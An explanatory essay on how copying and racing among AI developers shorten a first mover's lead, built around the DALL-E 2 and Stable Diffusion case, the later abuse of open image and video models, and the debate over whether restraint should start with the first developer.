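# How copying and racing among AI developers shorten the first mover's lead

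## What a lead is and why followers catch up

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rarely keep a new capability to themselves for long. For example, OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which generates images from text, in 2022, and a freely downloadable rival appeared within five months. The length of this head start matters because the leading company has to do whatever it hopes to do with it, such as testing the model or warning governments, before others catch up.

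A *first mover*, or originator, is the developer that first demonstrates a capability, whether or not it releases the model. A *follower* reaches the capability after someone else has shown it. The *frontier* is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Some followers were already working on the same idea and would have reached the capability anyway. Others engage in *copycatting*, which means building a system because a rival has shown one, and partly by using what the rival has shown. Copycatting need not involve taking anyone's code or files.

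Who came first can depend on what is counted. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, distinguish between being first to create the technology, to introduce a product, and to actively develop the market. Business research usually goes by the first commercial product. In AI the first demonstration is a better marker, since a company may have a working model for weeks before outsiders can use it. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that employees of the AI company Anthropic had a model called Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it launched on 7 April. The February version may have differed from the launched one, but measuring from launch dates could put the start of a lead that much too late.

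### What a developer gives away

A current AI model consists largely of a vast set of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, which the developer adjusts by running data through the model on many specialised chips. The weights are the finished product, and making another model takes the method, the data and the engineers' experience. A developer can disclose some of these and keep the rest secret.

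An announcement gives rivals the least information, but it is still useful. Even if it doesn't explain the method, it provides *proof of concept*, the knowledge that the result is possible. A research manager who could not justify a large computing budget for a speculative idea can justify one much more easily once another company has shown that it works.

A research paper gives followers all or part of the method: the design of the model, the kind and amount of data, the size of the training run, and sometimes the approaches that failed. A follower still has to find the chips and the people, but it can skip many of the experiments.

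The developer of a hosted product keeps the weights on its own servers and sends answers to users over the internet. A rival can probe the model at length and train its own model on the answers (a technique called distillation). The developer keeps some control because it can see how customers use the service and can close accounts.

Followers gain the most when they can download a model's weights. A model has *open weights* when anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and alter them. A follower has the model's capabilities as soon as it has downloaded the weights and found hardware to run them on, and the developer cannot revoke access. The follower may still be unable to build the next model, because a developer can release the weights but withhold the data and training code.

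A company doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can sell access to a model while publishing almost nothing about how it works. It can also choose *restricted release*, which means giving the model only to selected users or holding it back for a time. If it announces the model, rivals still get the proof of concept.

Firms also leak information they never chose to disclose. Lieberman and Montgomery list staff who change employers, informal technical talk, reverse engineering and plant tours among the routes. The economist Edwin Mansfield (1985) studied how fast this happens, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they had detailed information on how it worked within about a year. A project that runs for two or three years is therefore unlikely to surprise competitors when it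 ends.

### Lag and catch-up time

People who say that one developer is "six months behind" another may mean either the *lag* or the *catch-up time*. The lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now, and the same interval is the leader's *lead*. Catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 calls the lag the backward-looking gap and catch-up time the forward-looking gap, and observes that people usually quote the lag because catch-up time is a forecast that depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and much else.

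They can be far apart. For example, suppose a test measures capability in points, and from the start of the year the leader gains 10 points a month while the follower gains 5.

| End of month | Leader, if it keeps moving | Leader, if it stops in June | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| June | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| September | 90 | 60 | 45 |
| December | 120 | 60 | 60 |

In June the follower scores 30. The leader scored 30 in March, so the lag is three months. The follower needs another 30 points to reach the leader's current score of 60. At 5 points a month, that takes until December, so its catch-up time is six months.

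If the leader keeps moving, it will be at 120 when the follower reaches 60 in December. The lag will then be six months, because the leader passed 60 in June. In general, today's catch-up time equals the lag on the day the follower reaches today's frontier. If the catch-up time is longer than the current lag, the lead is growing.

Lag is a poor guide to how long a leader can pause before a follower catches up. If the leader stops in June, the follower draws level in December, six months later, which is twice the June lag. In September the lag would be four and a half months, longer than in June, because the leader passed the follower's September score of 45 points in mid-May. Yet the follower would need only three more months to catch up.

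The lag can also overstate how long a follower will take to catch up. A follower that gained 15 points a month from June, perhaps because it had plenty to copy, would reach 60 in two months, less than the three-month lag. Its pace may also depend on the leader, since a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to imitate. The two figures do differ for real models. Looking back, scaling01 put the best Chinese model of July 2026 four to five months behind, but gave central estimates of eight to nine months from the April launch of Mythos Preview for two Chinese labs to match that model.

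### Why imitation is usually cheaper and quicker

Economists long assumed that copying a product costs less than inventing it. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner quantified the difference in 1981. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes their work as the first empirical study of the topic. It covered 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. For 34 of these, an imitator already existed; for the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what imitation would require. Costs included everything from applied research to the factory and the marketing start-up, and the study considered only legal imitation.

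On average, the imitator spent about 65 percent of what the innovator had spent and took about 70 percent of the time. The cost ratio varied widely, and for about half the products it was either below 40 percent or above 90 percent. For roughly one in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation. In many of those cases, Mansfield found that the reason was know-how, meaning experience with related products and processes that patents do not disclose and outsiders cannot readily get.

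The 70 percent figure measures time from the start of the imitator's own research, not from the first mover's launch. Suppose a product took the first mover 20 months of work. An imitator that needs 70 percent of that, or 14 months, and begins on launch day will finish 14 months after the launch. If it heard of the project early and began ten months before launch, it will finish four months after. Mansfield's two findings therefore compound each other, because an imitator can start sooner when information leaks and finish faster by copying.

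Followers save mostly because someone else has already resolved much of the uncertainty. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* explains that followers can "free ride" on the pioneer's research, from which they may learn both the best technical approach and what customers want. In many industries, early products differ widely and then converge on one "dominant design". A firm that enters at that point avoids repeating the failed experiments.

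Copying can still be expensive, even when it costs less than inventing. The economist Scherer writes that an imitator of a new airliner may have to spend as much and take as long as the first mover. He also cites a 1987 survey by Levin and colleagues, in which duplicating a major unpatented product cost more than half of the first mover's research and development budget in 86 percent of industries. Large AI models are somewhat like airliners in this respect, because a follower that trains its own must pay for the computing again, however much it knows about the method.

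Patents often did little to slow imitators. Within four years of launch, competitors had imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products in Mansfield's sample. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent, with drugs the main exception at about 30 percent. For about half of the innovations, firms thought patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months.

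Over the twentieth century, competitors also began entering new markets much sooner. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between a product's commercial introduction and the first competitor's entry for 46 major innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years around the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86. They attribute the fall largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which eroded the first mover's cost advantage, and partly to the growth of markets. A competitor can enter with an inferior product, so these figures do not show how long the pioneers stayed technically ahead.

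### What protects a first mover

Although followers save a third of the cost, going first has advantages. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) identified three sources of them in *First-Mover Advantages*, the paper that organised research on the question. The first mover may lead in technology, through accumulated experience or success in patent races. It may buy up scarce assets before others want them. And its customers may find it hard or expensive to switch. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. They also described the advantages of coming late. Followers can free-ride on the first mover, wait until uncertainty is resolved, enter when technology shifts, and exploit the inertia of established firms.

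Most of these protections defend sales, which can outlast technical superiority. Money market funds are easy to imitate, yet Lieberman and Montgomery report average market shares of 29.2 percent for first movers, 19.2 percent for second movers and 5.7 percent for third. Huff and Robinson (1994), in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, found across 34 categories of consumer goods that a longer head start brought a larger advantage in market share, which second entrants took more than two decades to eliminate. An AI company could likewise keep its customers for years after rivals had matched its model, but that would not help a plan that relied on no one else having the capability.

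Lieberman points out that technical leads are harder to defend, especially where progress is rapid, because rivals can leapfrog the pioneer's technology. The risk is greatest when buyers also broadly agree on which product is better. AI models meet both conditions fairly well, at least on tasks with a clear right answer.

### Copying and racing

Copying and racing both affect the first mover's lead. Copying moves knowledge from the leader to the followers and brings them closer, even if the leader ignores them. In a *race*, each developer moves faster because it expects the others to. Developers can race without learning anything technical from each other, because racing depends only on what they believe their rivals will do. Racing affects how carefully they work as well as how fast.

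Racing can shorten a lead even if nobody copies anything. If both speeds in the example above double, the leader reaches 60 and the follower 30 at the end of March. They are still 30 points apart, but the lag falls from three months to a month and a half, which leaves half as much time for any safety work that takes a fixed number of weeks.

Easy copying could speed a leader up or slow it down. A leader with followers close behind has reason to hurry. However, Mansfield recalls Kenneth Arrow's argument that firms have little incentive to innovate if others can imitate them at a much lower cost. The firms in Mansfield's sample still routinely launched products that others could imitate for two-thirds of the cost, mostly because they expected to profit even if imitators appeared within a few years.

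Three views of what AI developers should do rest on different interpretations of copying and racing. One is that restraint must start with the first developer, because its demonstration prompts the others to follow. Another is that a responsible leader should build a long lead and use it for safety work. A third is that capabilities should be allowed to spread, so that no company or state holds them alone.

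Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about how long leads last and whether they are getting shorter, which matters because a shorter lead leaves less time for safety work. They also disagree about whether followers rely chiefly on papers, a product's outputs, or just knowing that something works. If knowing that it works is enough, closing off a model will achieve little once the developer announces it. Another question is whether rivalry makes developers less careful, or whether customers and reputation hold them to a standard. It is also unclear whether followers would keep their pace if the leader slowed down, or run short of things to copy. The answer could change if the leader hands much of its research to AI systems, which might let it pull away faster than anyone can imitate.

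## From DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion and what followed

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 and kept the model on its own servers. On 22 August, 138 days later, the London start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable image generator whose weights anyone could download. The researchers behind Stable Diffusion had published its central method in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, so they had not copied the method from that product.

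### From the announcement to the open release

The first DALL-E, from January 2021, could draw pictures from a written description. DALL-E 2 worked at higher resolution and could also edit existing pictures, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s DALL-E 2 image generator creates fantastic images from text-based descriptions* (2022), published on the day of the announcement. The technical paper followed a week later, on 13 April. The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) now lists the paper under March, but an archived copy of the post lists it under April (OpenAI, 2022).

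*OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, by Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, lists ten precautions OpenAI took against misuse of DALL-E 2. OpenAI removed offensive images from the training data, had an independent team look for problems, and kept the weights private. It made people explain why they wanted access and then put them on a waiting list. Filters checked each prompt for explicit content and famous names, and others checked the images. OpenAI also suspended users who kept entering suspicious prompts.

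These measures seem to have worked. Although Casper and his co-authors sharply criticized OpenAI, they knew of no clear case in which anyone had made particularly offensive images with DALL-E 2. Researchers later got some explicit content past the filters, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the model at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

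OpenAI gave people access to DALL·E 2 gradually, beginning with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. On 18 May it started adding up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list, as it announced in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). On 20 July it followed with a paid beta version for a million users.

Other developers had matched or approached DALL-E 2 before Stable Diffusion was released. Google had built a text-to-image model called Imagen, which had a simpler design than DALL-E 2 but relied on a very large language model to interpret the prompt, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains. Google declined to release it because of the potential for abuse, according to *Text-to-image AI* (2022) by Hany Farid, a computer scientist who specialises in detecting fake images. A start-up called Midjourney opened its generator to the public in mid-July, about 100 days after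 the DALL-E 2 announcement. The 138 days to Stable Diffusion therefore measure how long it took for a comparable model to become downloadable.

Stability AI announced on 10 August that it would give Stable Diffusion to about 1,000 researchers, ActuIA reported. More than 10,000 people had already been testing it and were making 1.7 million images a day. The weights leaked on 17 August, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which also records that users of the message board 4chan made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called the leak "unfortunate", according to a TechCrunch article that Mind Matters (2022) quotes.

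The leak defeated Stability AI's attempt to screen early users, but it brought public access forward by only five days. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described two safeguards: a licence that made users responsible for legal and ethical use, and a safety classifier, switched on by default, that removed unwanted images. Neither gave Stability AI much control, because a developer can hardly enforce a licence against people who run the model on their own computers, and who could also turn off the classifier.

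Within a week of the model's release, outsiders had built a version for Apple laptops, a Photoshop plug-in and a free graphical interface, according to the programmer Willison (2022) in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. His favourite new feature turned a crude sketch into a detailed picture. He had often tried and failed to get an exact composition from DALL-E with text alone.

OpenAI ended its waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator*, 2022). By then, 1.5 million users were making two million images a day. OpenAI credited better filters and lessons from earlier use, while VentureBeat pointed to the growing number of start-ups with more accessible products. Competition may have hastened the decision, but OpenAI had been widening access since May. There is stronger evidence of competitive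 pressure in OpenAI's decision to relax its limits on images of recognisable people shortly after Stability AI's announcement. Farid concluded that Stability AI had made the caution of Google and OpenAI "largely irrelevant".

### How the two models work

Both models use a technique called diffusion. During training, a computer adds random noise to an image, and a neural network predicts the added noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate a picture, the computer starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of tens or hundreds of steps. The network also receives the caption in numerical form, which steers the picture towards what the caption describes.

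DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that learned from captioned images. CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the DALL-E 2 paper, split the task in two. One model, the prior, uses the caption to produce a plausible image embedding. Another, the decoder, draws a picture from that embedding. In symbols:

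P(image | caption) = P(image | embedding, caption) × P(embedding | caption)

The decoder's picture is only 64 by 64 pixels. Two more models enlarge it, first to 256 by 256 and then to 1,024 by 1,024.

Diffusion takes a lot of computation when the network has to process every pixel at every step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) noted in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training the best diffusion models of the time took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip. Much of that computation went into detail that people can barely see.

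Their solution, called latent diffusion, first trains a separate network to compress and restore images. The diffusion model then works only on the compressed version, and the first network turns the result into a full picture. For example, if the compression shrinks each side by a factor of eight, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, so the diffusion model processes 4,096 positions instead of 262,144.

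This saving made the open release matter much more. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the model could produce an image in a few seconds on a consumer graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. If it had needed a data centre, far fewer people could have used the weights.

### How far Stable Diffusion was a copy

Stable Diffusion's method came from the latent diffusion paper, not from DALL-E 2. Robin Rombach of LMU Munich and Patrick Esser of the company Runway co-wrote that paper, released code and trained models with it, and then led the work on Stable Diffusion. In a later dispute over who could distribute the model, Runway replied in Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* thread that Stable Diffusion continued its own research with LMU Munich, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing. Stability AI describes Stable Diffusion as a joint release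 with researchers from both.

Some borrowing went the other way. Ramesh and colleagues write that they followed Rombach and colleagues in training the models that enlarge DALL-E 2's images. To reduce computation, they trained on small crops of the pictures and then applied the models to whole ones.

Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION, a non-profit that released a public collection of 5.85 billion links to captioned images in March 2022. Stability AI's developers concentrated on a subset of images that a computer model had rated as attractive. OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on a private collection of about 650 million captioned images.

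OpenAI's clearest technical contribution to Stable Diffusion was CLIP, which it had released openly in January 2021. The first version of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder to turn prompts into numbers, and the program that picked out attractive images was also based on CLIP. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's weights private in 2022, but this did not stop others from using CLIP, which had already been public for 15 months.

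Stable Diffusion did without the prior, the most distinctive part of DALL-E 2, and passes the encoded caption straight to the diffusion network. OpenAI's own tests suggest why a follower could skip this step. Ramesh and colleagues trained two small systems, one with a prior and one that worked directly from the caption's embedding. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the system with the prior scored 7.99 and the other 9.16. Human judges preferred the system with the prior 57 percent of the time for realism and 53.1 percent of the time for matching the caption. The caption-matching result had a margin of error of 3.1 points, so it was barely better than chance.

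OpenAI had also published a text-to-image diffusion model called GLIDE in December 2021. Ramesh and colleagues found DALL-E 2's images comparable in quality to GLIDE's, though more varied. Anyone following the field could therefore have seen four months before DALL-E 2 that the approach worked. Stable Diffusion's open release came about eight months after GLIDE.

Casper and his co-authors call Stable Diffusion a copycat and write that Stability AI confirmed DALL-E 2 as a principal source of inspiration. The launch announcement gives DALL-E 2 less emphasis, presenting the model as building on latent diffusion, "combined with insights from" the work of Stability AI's lead developer as well as DALL-E 2, Imagen and many others. It doesn't specify those insights.

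DALL-E 2 may have mattered more to the decision to pay for training. Stability AI had existed since 2020 but came to public attention only in the summer of 2022, after DALL-E 2 had shown how many people wanted such a tool. Investors soon valued the company at $1 billion in its first funding round. These facts don't show whether Stability AI would have paid for the training anyway. On the evidence available, Stable Diffusion was partly a copycat. Its developers probably benefited from the proof of concept and from some published ideas, but they had worked out the main method themselves.

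### The cost of training and the speed of the follower

Mostaque said that the training run used 256 A100s, a newer Nvidia chip, for about 150,000 chip-hours in total. This cost about $600,000 at market prices, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. He guessed that DALL-E 2 had needed about a million A100 hours, which would cost $4 million at the same rate. OpenAI did not confirm his estimate.

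The figures for Stable Diffusion are uncertain too. *Import AI 328* (Clark, 2023) gives the original price as about $300,000 and also cites Mostaque. Fortune (2024) reports that people had raised questions about Mostaque's credibility months before he resigned in March 2024. Even the higher figure leaves out earlier research and salaries. Still, later work supports the general claim that such models were cheap. The start-up Mosaic found a way to train a similar model for $160,000 within a few months, and for under $50,000 by May 2023.

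If 256 chips shared 150,000 hours of work equally, the run lasted about 24 days. That fits the company's statement in August that it had trained the model over the previous month. Training therefore took less than a fifth of the 138 days, leaving the rest for assembling the data, testing the model and deciding to go ahead.

The case shows that a follower can move very quickly when the method is public, the data are free and the training run is relatively cheap. The follower's starting point also matters, as Mansfield's work on imitation implies. Stable Diffusion's researchers had been developing their method before DALL-E 2 came out, so 138 days understates the time needed to build such a model from scratch after seeing a rival's. The figure also isn't an exact measure of OpenAI's lead, which began before the announcement.

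A model that costs a thousand times as much could be much harder for a follower to match. The follower would have to raise the money and get the chips, and would have much more to lose if the training run failed. The 2022 case offers no evidence on how long that would take, and the record for large language models is a better guide.

### The abuse that followed

People made fake sexual images long before 2022, and programs that generate nude images of clothed people became more available from 2017. However, the early tools took skill or time, and the results were often unconvincing. Stable Diffusion removed much of that difficulty. Its developers had trained it on loosely filtered web images, which included pornography and, as researchers discovered in 2023, some child sexual abuse material.

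The first abuse mostly targeted celebrities. Reddit soon banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography for breaking its rules on non-consensual intimate images. Within months, volunteers had built easier-to-use tools on top of the open model, and private individuals became targets too. Kamachee and colleagues report that the great majority of the images depict women and girls.

Several organisations have tried to measure the growth:

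- The research firm Graphika counted more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023 to the websites of 34 services that made synthetic intimate images without consent.
- The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.
- The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that the number of realistic AI-made videos of child sexual abuse it discovered rose by 26,362 percent between 2024 and 2025.

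These figures leave little doubt that the problem grew, but they don't isolate the effect of Stable Diffusion. The reports to the US centre also cover other uses of AI in child exploitation, such as guides to grooming. In the British figure, the number of videos rose about 265-fold, which suggests that the charity had found very few in 2024. Investigators may also have become better at finding and recognising such material. Kamachee and colleagues have more direct evidence on which models people used, and they attribute the harm mainly to a few open-weight models with weak safeguards.

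Casper and his co-authors concluded that OpenAI shared responsibility for the harm because it had shown others what was possible. Stable Diffusion's origins weaken the argument for that conclusion but don't refute it. Stability AI's responsibility is easier to establish because it chose how to train and release the model.

### A safer second version

In November 2022, three months after releasing Stable Diffusion, Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data for version 2. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* (Meyer, 2022) recounts that Mostaque told users it would be a disaster to let people make both images of children and pornography, so the company had to block one of them. Farid reports that some users had already created child abuse images. Version 2 also made it harder to imitate living artists or depict celebrities, because a new text encoder built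 by LAION replaced OpenAI's CLIP.

Many users disliked the new version and stayed with the old one. To measure the result, Kamachee and colleagues counted the models that users had tagged as sexually explicit on Civitai, a website for sharing modified image models. The last column is calculated from their ratios.

| Original model | First released | Explicit modified models | Explicit models for each other model | Other modified models |
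|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August 2022 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | November 2022 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Version 2 attracted about 200 times fewer explicit models than version 1, which Kamachee and colleagues treat as a success for filtering. But it also attracted about 80 times fewer models of other kinds, as the last column shows, so most of the drop reflects its general unpopularity. The explicit share still fell substantially, from a third of all models for version 1 to a sixth for version 2, and filtering probably drove away some users who wanted explicit images. Those users could keep using version 1, though, because Stability AI had no way to recall it.

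The company seems to have reversed course with its next major model, Stable Diffusion XL, in July 2023. The model's technical report gave no details about explicit training data, but Kamachee and colleagues infer from the sharp rise in explicit use that Stability AI had stopped filtering so strictly. If they are right, Stability AI relaxed a safety measure within eight months because of pressure from users.

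### Video, Grok and the new laws

By 2025, video generators were divided in a similar way. OpenAI and Google offered Sora and Veo as hosted services, while other developers released models with open weights. Kamachee and colleagues identified ten popular families of open video models and counted how often each appeared in searches on Reddit and Civitai. Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 16 percent of the results in general Reddit forums and 40 percent in sexual ones. The counts include explicit content of all kinds, so they are only a rough guide to abuse.

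Alibaba reported filtering its training data but gave almost no details. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply. None of the developers' reports mentioned testing whether models produce explicit content after users train them further, even though modified models cause much of the harm.

Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee safety either. In late December 2025, people began using the image-editing feature of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of others without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. xAI had kept Grok's weights private, as OpenAI had with DALL-E 2, but its controls were much weaker. A company that hosts its own model can at least tighten the rules for everyone at once. After a public outcry, Musk's social network X, where people were using Grok, restricted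 some of the images.

Websites that distribute open models have found it harder to limit them. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to another site, Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that such restrictions still help, because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill who may give up if the tools are hard to find. They compare the problem to online piracy, where one study found that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, although determined users could still find the files. The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't show how much a similar policy would reduce sexual abuse.

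Lawmakers have mostly acted after the models spread. The US federal Take It Down Act targets the distribution of intimate images without consent, including those made with AI. Arkansas went further in April 2025 with a law that lets its attorney general sue a developer whose image generator lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make deepfakes. In the European Union, a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material will apply from December 2026, more than four years after Stable Diffusion's release.

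## The view that restraint must start with the first developer

In *The Slippery Slope from DALL-E 2 to Deepfake Anarchy*, a 2022 essay on DALL-E 2 and its imitators, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argue that a risky AI capability is easiest to control at the developer that first demonstrates it. They wanted society to act before a risky model spreads. Once a follower has copied the capability and released it openly, neither the first mover nor a regulator can take it back.

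### How copying defeats safeguards

A safeguard protects only the model that has it. OpenAI's filters stopped people from making explicit images with DALL-E 2, but those people could soon use Stable Diffusion instead. When a reader asked for the essay's main point, the authors replied that a safe system's safety measures were not effective if others copy the system and release it openly. They also criticised OpenAI's report on the risks of DALL-E 2 for barely mentioning copies, which they found odd because other researchers had already built BLOOM, an imitation of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

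Keeping a method secret only partly protects against copying. Publishing the method lets others repeat the work, but Casper and colleagues think that even a developer that reveals no details helps its followers, because showing that the work can be done makes a copy easier to fund.

How widely a capability is available depends on the least restricted way to get it. OpenAI made people wait for access to DALL-E 2, but it also published a paper on how the model worked. On this view, publishing the details of training cancels out any other limit on access.

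The last step in the argument is that first movers are easier to regulate than followers. There are fewer of them, since inventing is harder than copying, and they tend to have more money and talent. They also strongly influence how a technology spreads. For example, OpenAI reviewed applications to use DALL-E 2, whereas DeepMind openly released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

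If proof of concept is enough to attract followers, a first mover can avoid helping them only by not building the system or by keeping it secret. Casper and his co-authors accept much of this, and write that the best solution may be to cut back work on advanced general-purpose models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. They make an exception for cases where a risky capability is bound to arrive by a certain time and the only choice is between a more and a less dangerous version. The exception is large because any developer that believes its rivals are close can claim it.

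### Three conditions for developers that go ahead

The essay sets three conditions for responsible development. The first is a limited *scope of function*, meaning that people can't easily adapt a model built for a harmless purpose to a harmful one. A developer might limit the scope by selecting the training data more carefully, or by penalising the model during training for output outside its intended purpose.

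Later research suggests that developers can make such changes harder but can't rule them out. Kamachee and colleagues, who include two of the essay's three authors, acknowledge that with enough further training, users can always teach a filtered model to make explicit images. Most methods for removing an ability after training are fragile too, although one withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on explicit images and still let the model learn from harmless ones.

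Developers should also limit access. The mildest measures in the essay are filters and a ban on copying or screenshotting the output. Stricter ones include choosing who may use the model and keeping as much about it secret as possible. The authors think even barriers people can get around will discourage some abuse.

Finally, a developer should set out all the harms and benefits of its system and argue that the benefits are greater. Casper and his co-authors thought DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion failed this test. They saw little social benefit in image generators beyond entertainment, and the harm to victims of sexual deepfakes could be devastating.

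The essay doesn't say who should judge whether a developer has met these conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight models, found that developers still had no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of release, with a model's openness depending on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

### From originator to copier to distributor

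Casper and his co-authors want laws and norms to make misuse harder at each stage of a chain that runs from the originator to the copier and then to the distributors, such as social media companies, that spread the results. Contracts do little to bind those further down the chain. Stability AI never had to accept OpenAI's terms of use, and neither did anyone who used Stable Diffusion.

For originators, they look to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 2010 Google launched a social network, Google Buzz, that automatically exposed whom Gmail users contacted most, including doctors and lovers. A settlement with the FTC then required Google to create a privacy programme and accept regular independent audits. In a later case about children's privacy, the FTC made Google change how YouTube worked.

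These powers are limited because the FTC usually acts after the harm has happened, and the Buzz case depended on Google having broken promises in its privacy policy. OpenAI and Stability AI promised nothing about how their models would behave and put the responsibility on users. The paper therefore calls on regulators to require a basic level of safety before release, whatever a company has promised.

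They propose less for dealing with copiers. They suggest research on detecting copies, perhaps with a tool like the one YouTube uses to find re-uploaded videos, but doubt that originators would want to enforce their rights, since copies can add to the hype. Such a tool would also have found little of OpenAI's work in Stable Diffusion apart from CLIP, which OpenAI had released openly.

For distributors, the essay adopts proposals by the law professor Danielle Citron, who would let victims sue without revealing their names and let courts order platforms to remove intimate images. The authors think these measures only limit the damage, so they put more weight on restraint by the first developer.

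Kamachee and colleagues put more weight on the later stages. They say that developers contribute to foreseeable harm when they openly release capable video models without proper safeguards, and that websites hosting models designed for abuse make the harm worse. They also reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one company's precautions are pointless once another has released a model without them.

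The later position is hard to reconcile with the 2022 claim that a copy without safeguards had made OpenAI's precautions ineffective. The later position is more plausible, because many offenders have little technical skill and may give up.

### The case against racing to be a benevolent first

As Casper and his co-authors describe it, OpenAI and DeepMind both wanted to be first to build AI that would transform society, so that they could manage it responsibly. The essay objects that if such a company wins the race and others copy its system anyway, the world gets the technology sooner and still in unsafe hands. The argument has five premises:

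1. Racing brings transformative AI sooner.
2. An earlier arrival is more dangerous, because it leaves less time for safety work and regulation.
3. Followers will copy the winner's system before the winner can use its lead to make the world safer.
4. Some of those followers will be less careful than the winner.
5. No small group of people should control transformative AI, even if they mean well.

The first four claims are empirical, though people who agree on the dangers of an early arrival could still weigh them differently against the benefits. The fifth is moral and political, and measuring developers' leads cannot settle it.

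The 2022 case partly supports the premises about copying and carelessness, but Stable Diffusion was unusually quick and cheap to build. How long a lead needs to be also depends on what the leading developer plans to do with it. A few months might be enough to test a model but too short to negotiate a treaty.

A company that wants to win could reply that if it drops out, a less careful company will come first. Easy copying weakens this reply, because the less careful company gets the technology either way. The reply still has some force, since a careful winner would at least have time to prepare before others caught up.

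The paper adds that copying would probably bring more technology executives into control of AI without making it democratic. Stable Diffusion fits this prediction poorly, because anyone with a suitable graphics card could download and run it, although being able to use a model doesn't give people a say in what companies build. The prediction might hold better for systems that only a large data centre can run.

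### What readers objected to

One reader of the essay objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that if OpenAI didn't build such a system, someone else would. The authors replied that image generators open to this kind of abuse were probably inevitable, but "not this soon", and that any delay gives regulation and safety work a better chance to keep up. They added that coordination is easiest before a technology has spread.

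A delay can be valuable, but OpenAI probably couldn't have delayed Stable Diffusion for long by withholding DALL-E 2, since Stable Diffusion's main method was already public. Withholding CLIP might have slowed Stable Diffusion more, but CLIP can't generate images, so its part in later abuse was much harder to foresee.

The same commenter compared image generators to film. In the 1910s, someone could have dismissed film as mere entertainment and warned of its use for propaganda. Another commenter pointed out that people use cameras for voyeurism, yet society doesn't restrict them for that reason. The authors answered that film had obvious uses in education and communication, and that they didn't expect image generators to become as valuable.

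One author liked the second commenter's suggestion to use generated images in lessons and presentations. The author thought a model trained on a smaller, more relevant set of pictures would probably do the job with less risk, but gave no evidence that it would work as well.

Another reader wanted to regulate the use of the technology instead of its creation. The reader argued that society limits what people may do with gene editing but still values research on the method. Photoshop can also produce fake pornography and counterfeit money, and banning tools with so many uses would have prevented much of the last century's progress. Legislators could simply make it a crime to create or share sexual deepfakes.

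One author saw no real conflict with the essay and said that legal limits on use would be acceptable if they worked. But nobody had good technical means of preventing misuse or enforcing such limits, the author said, so developers might have to delay more powerful models in the meantime. This argument is strongest for open weights, although a law on use would still have some effect there because the police can investigate the images people share.

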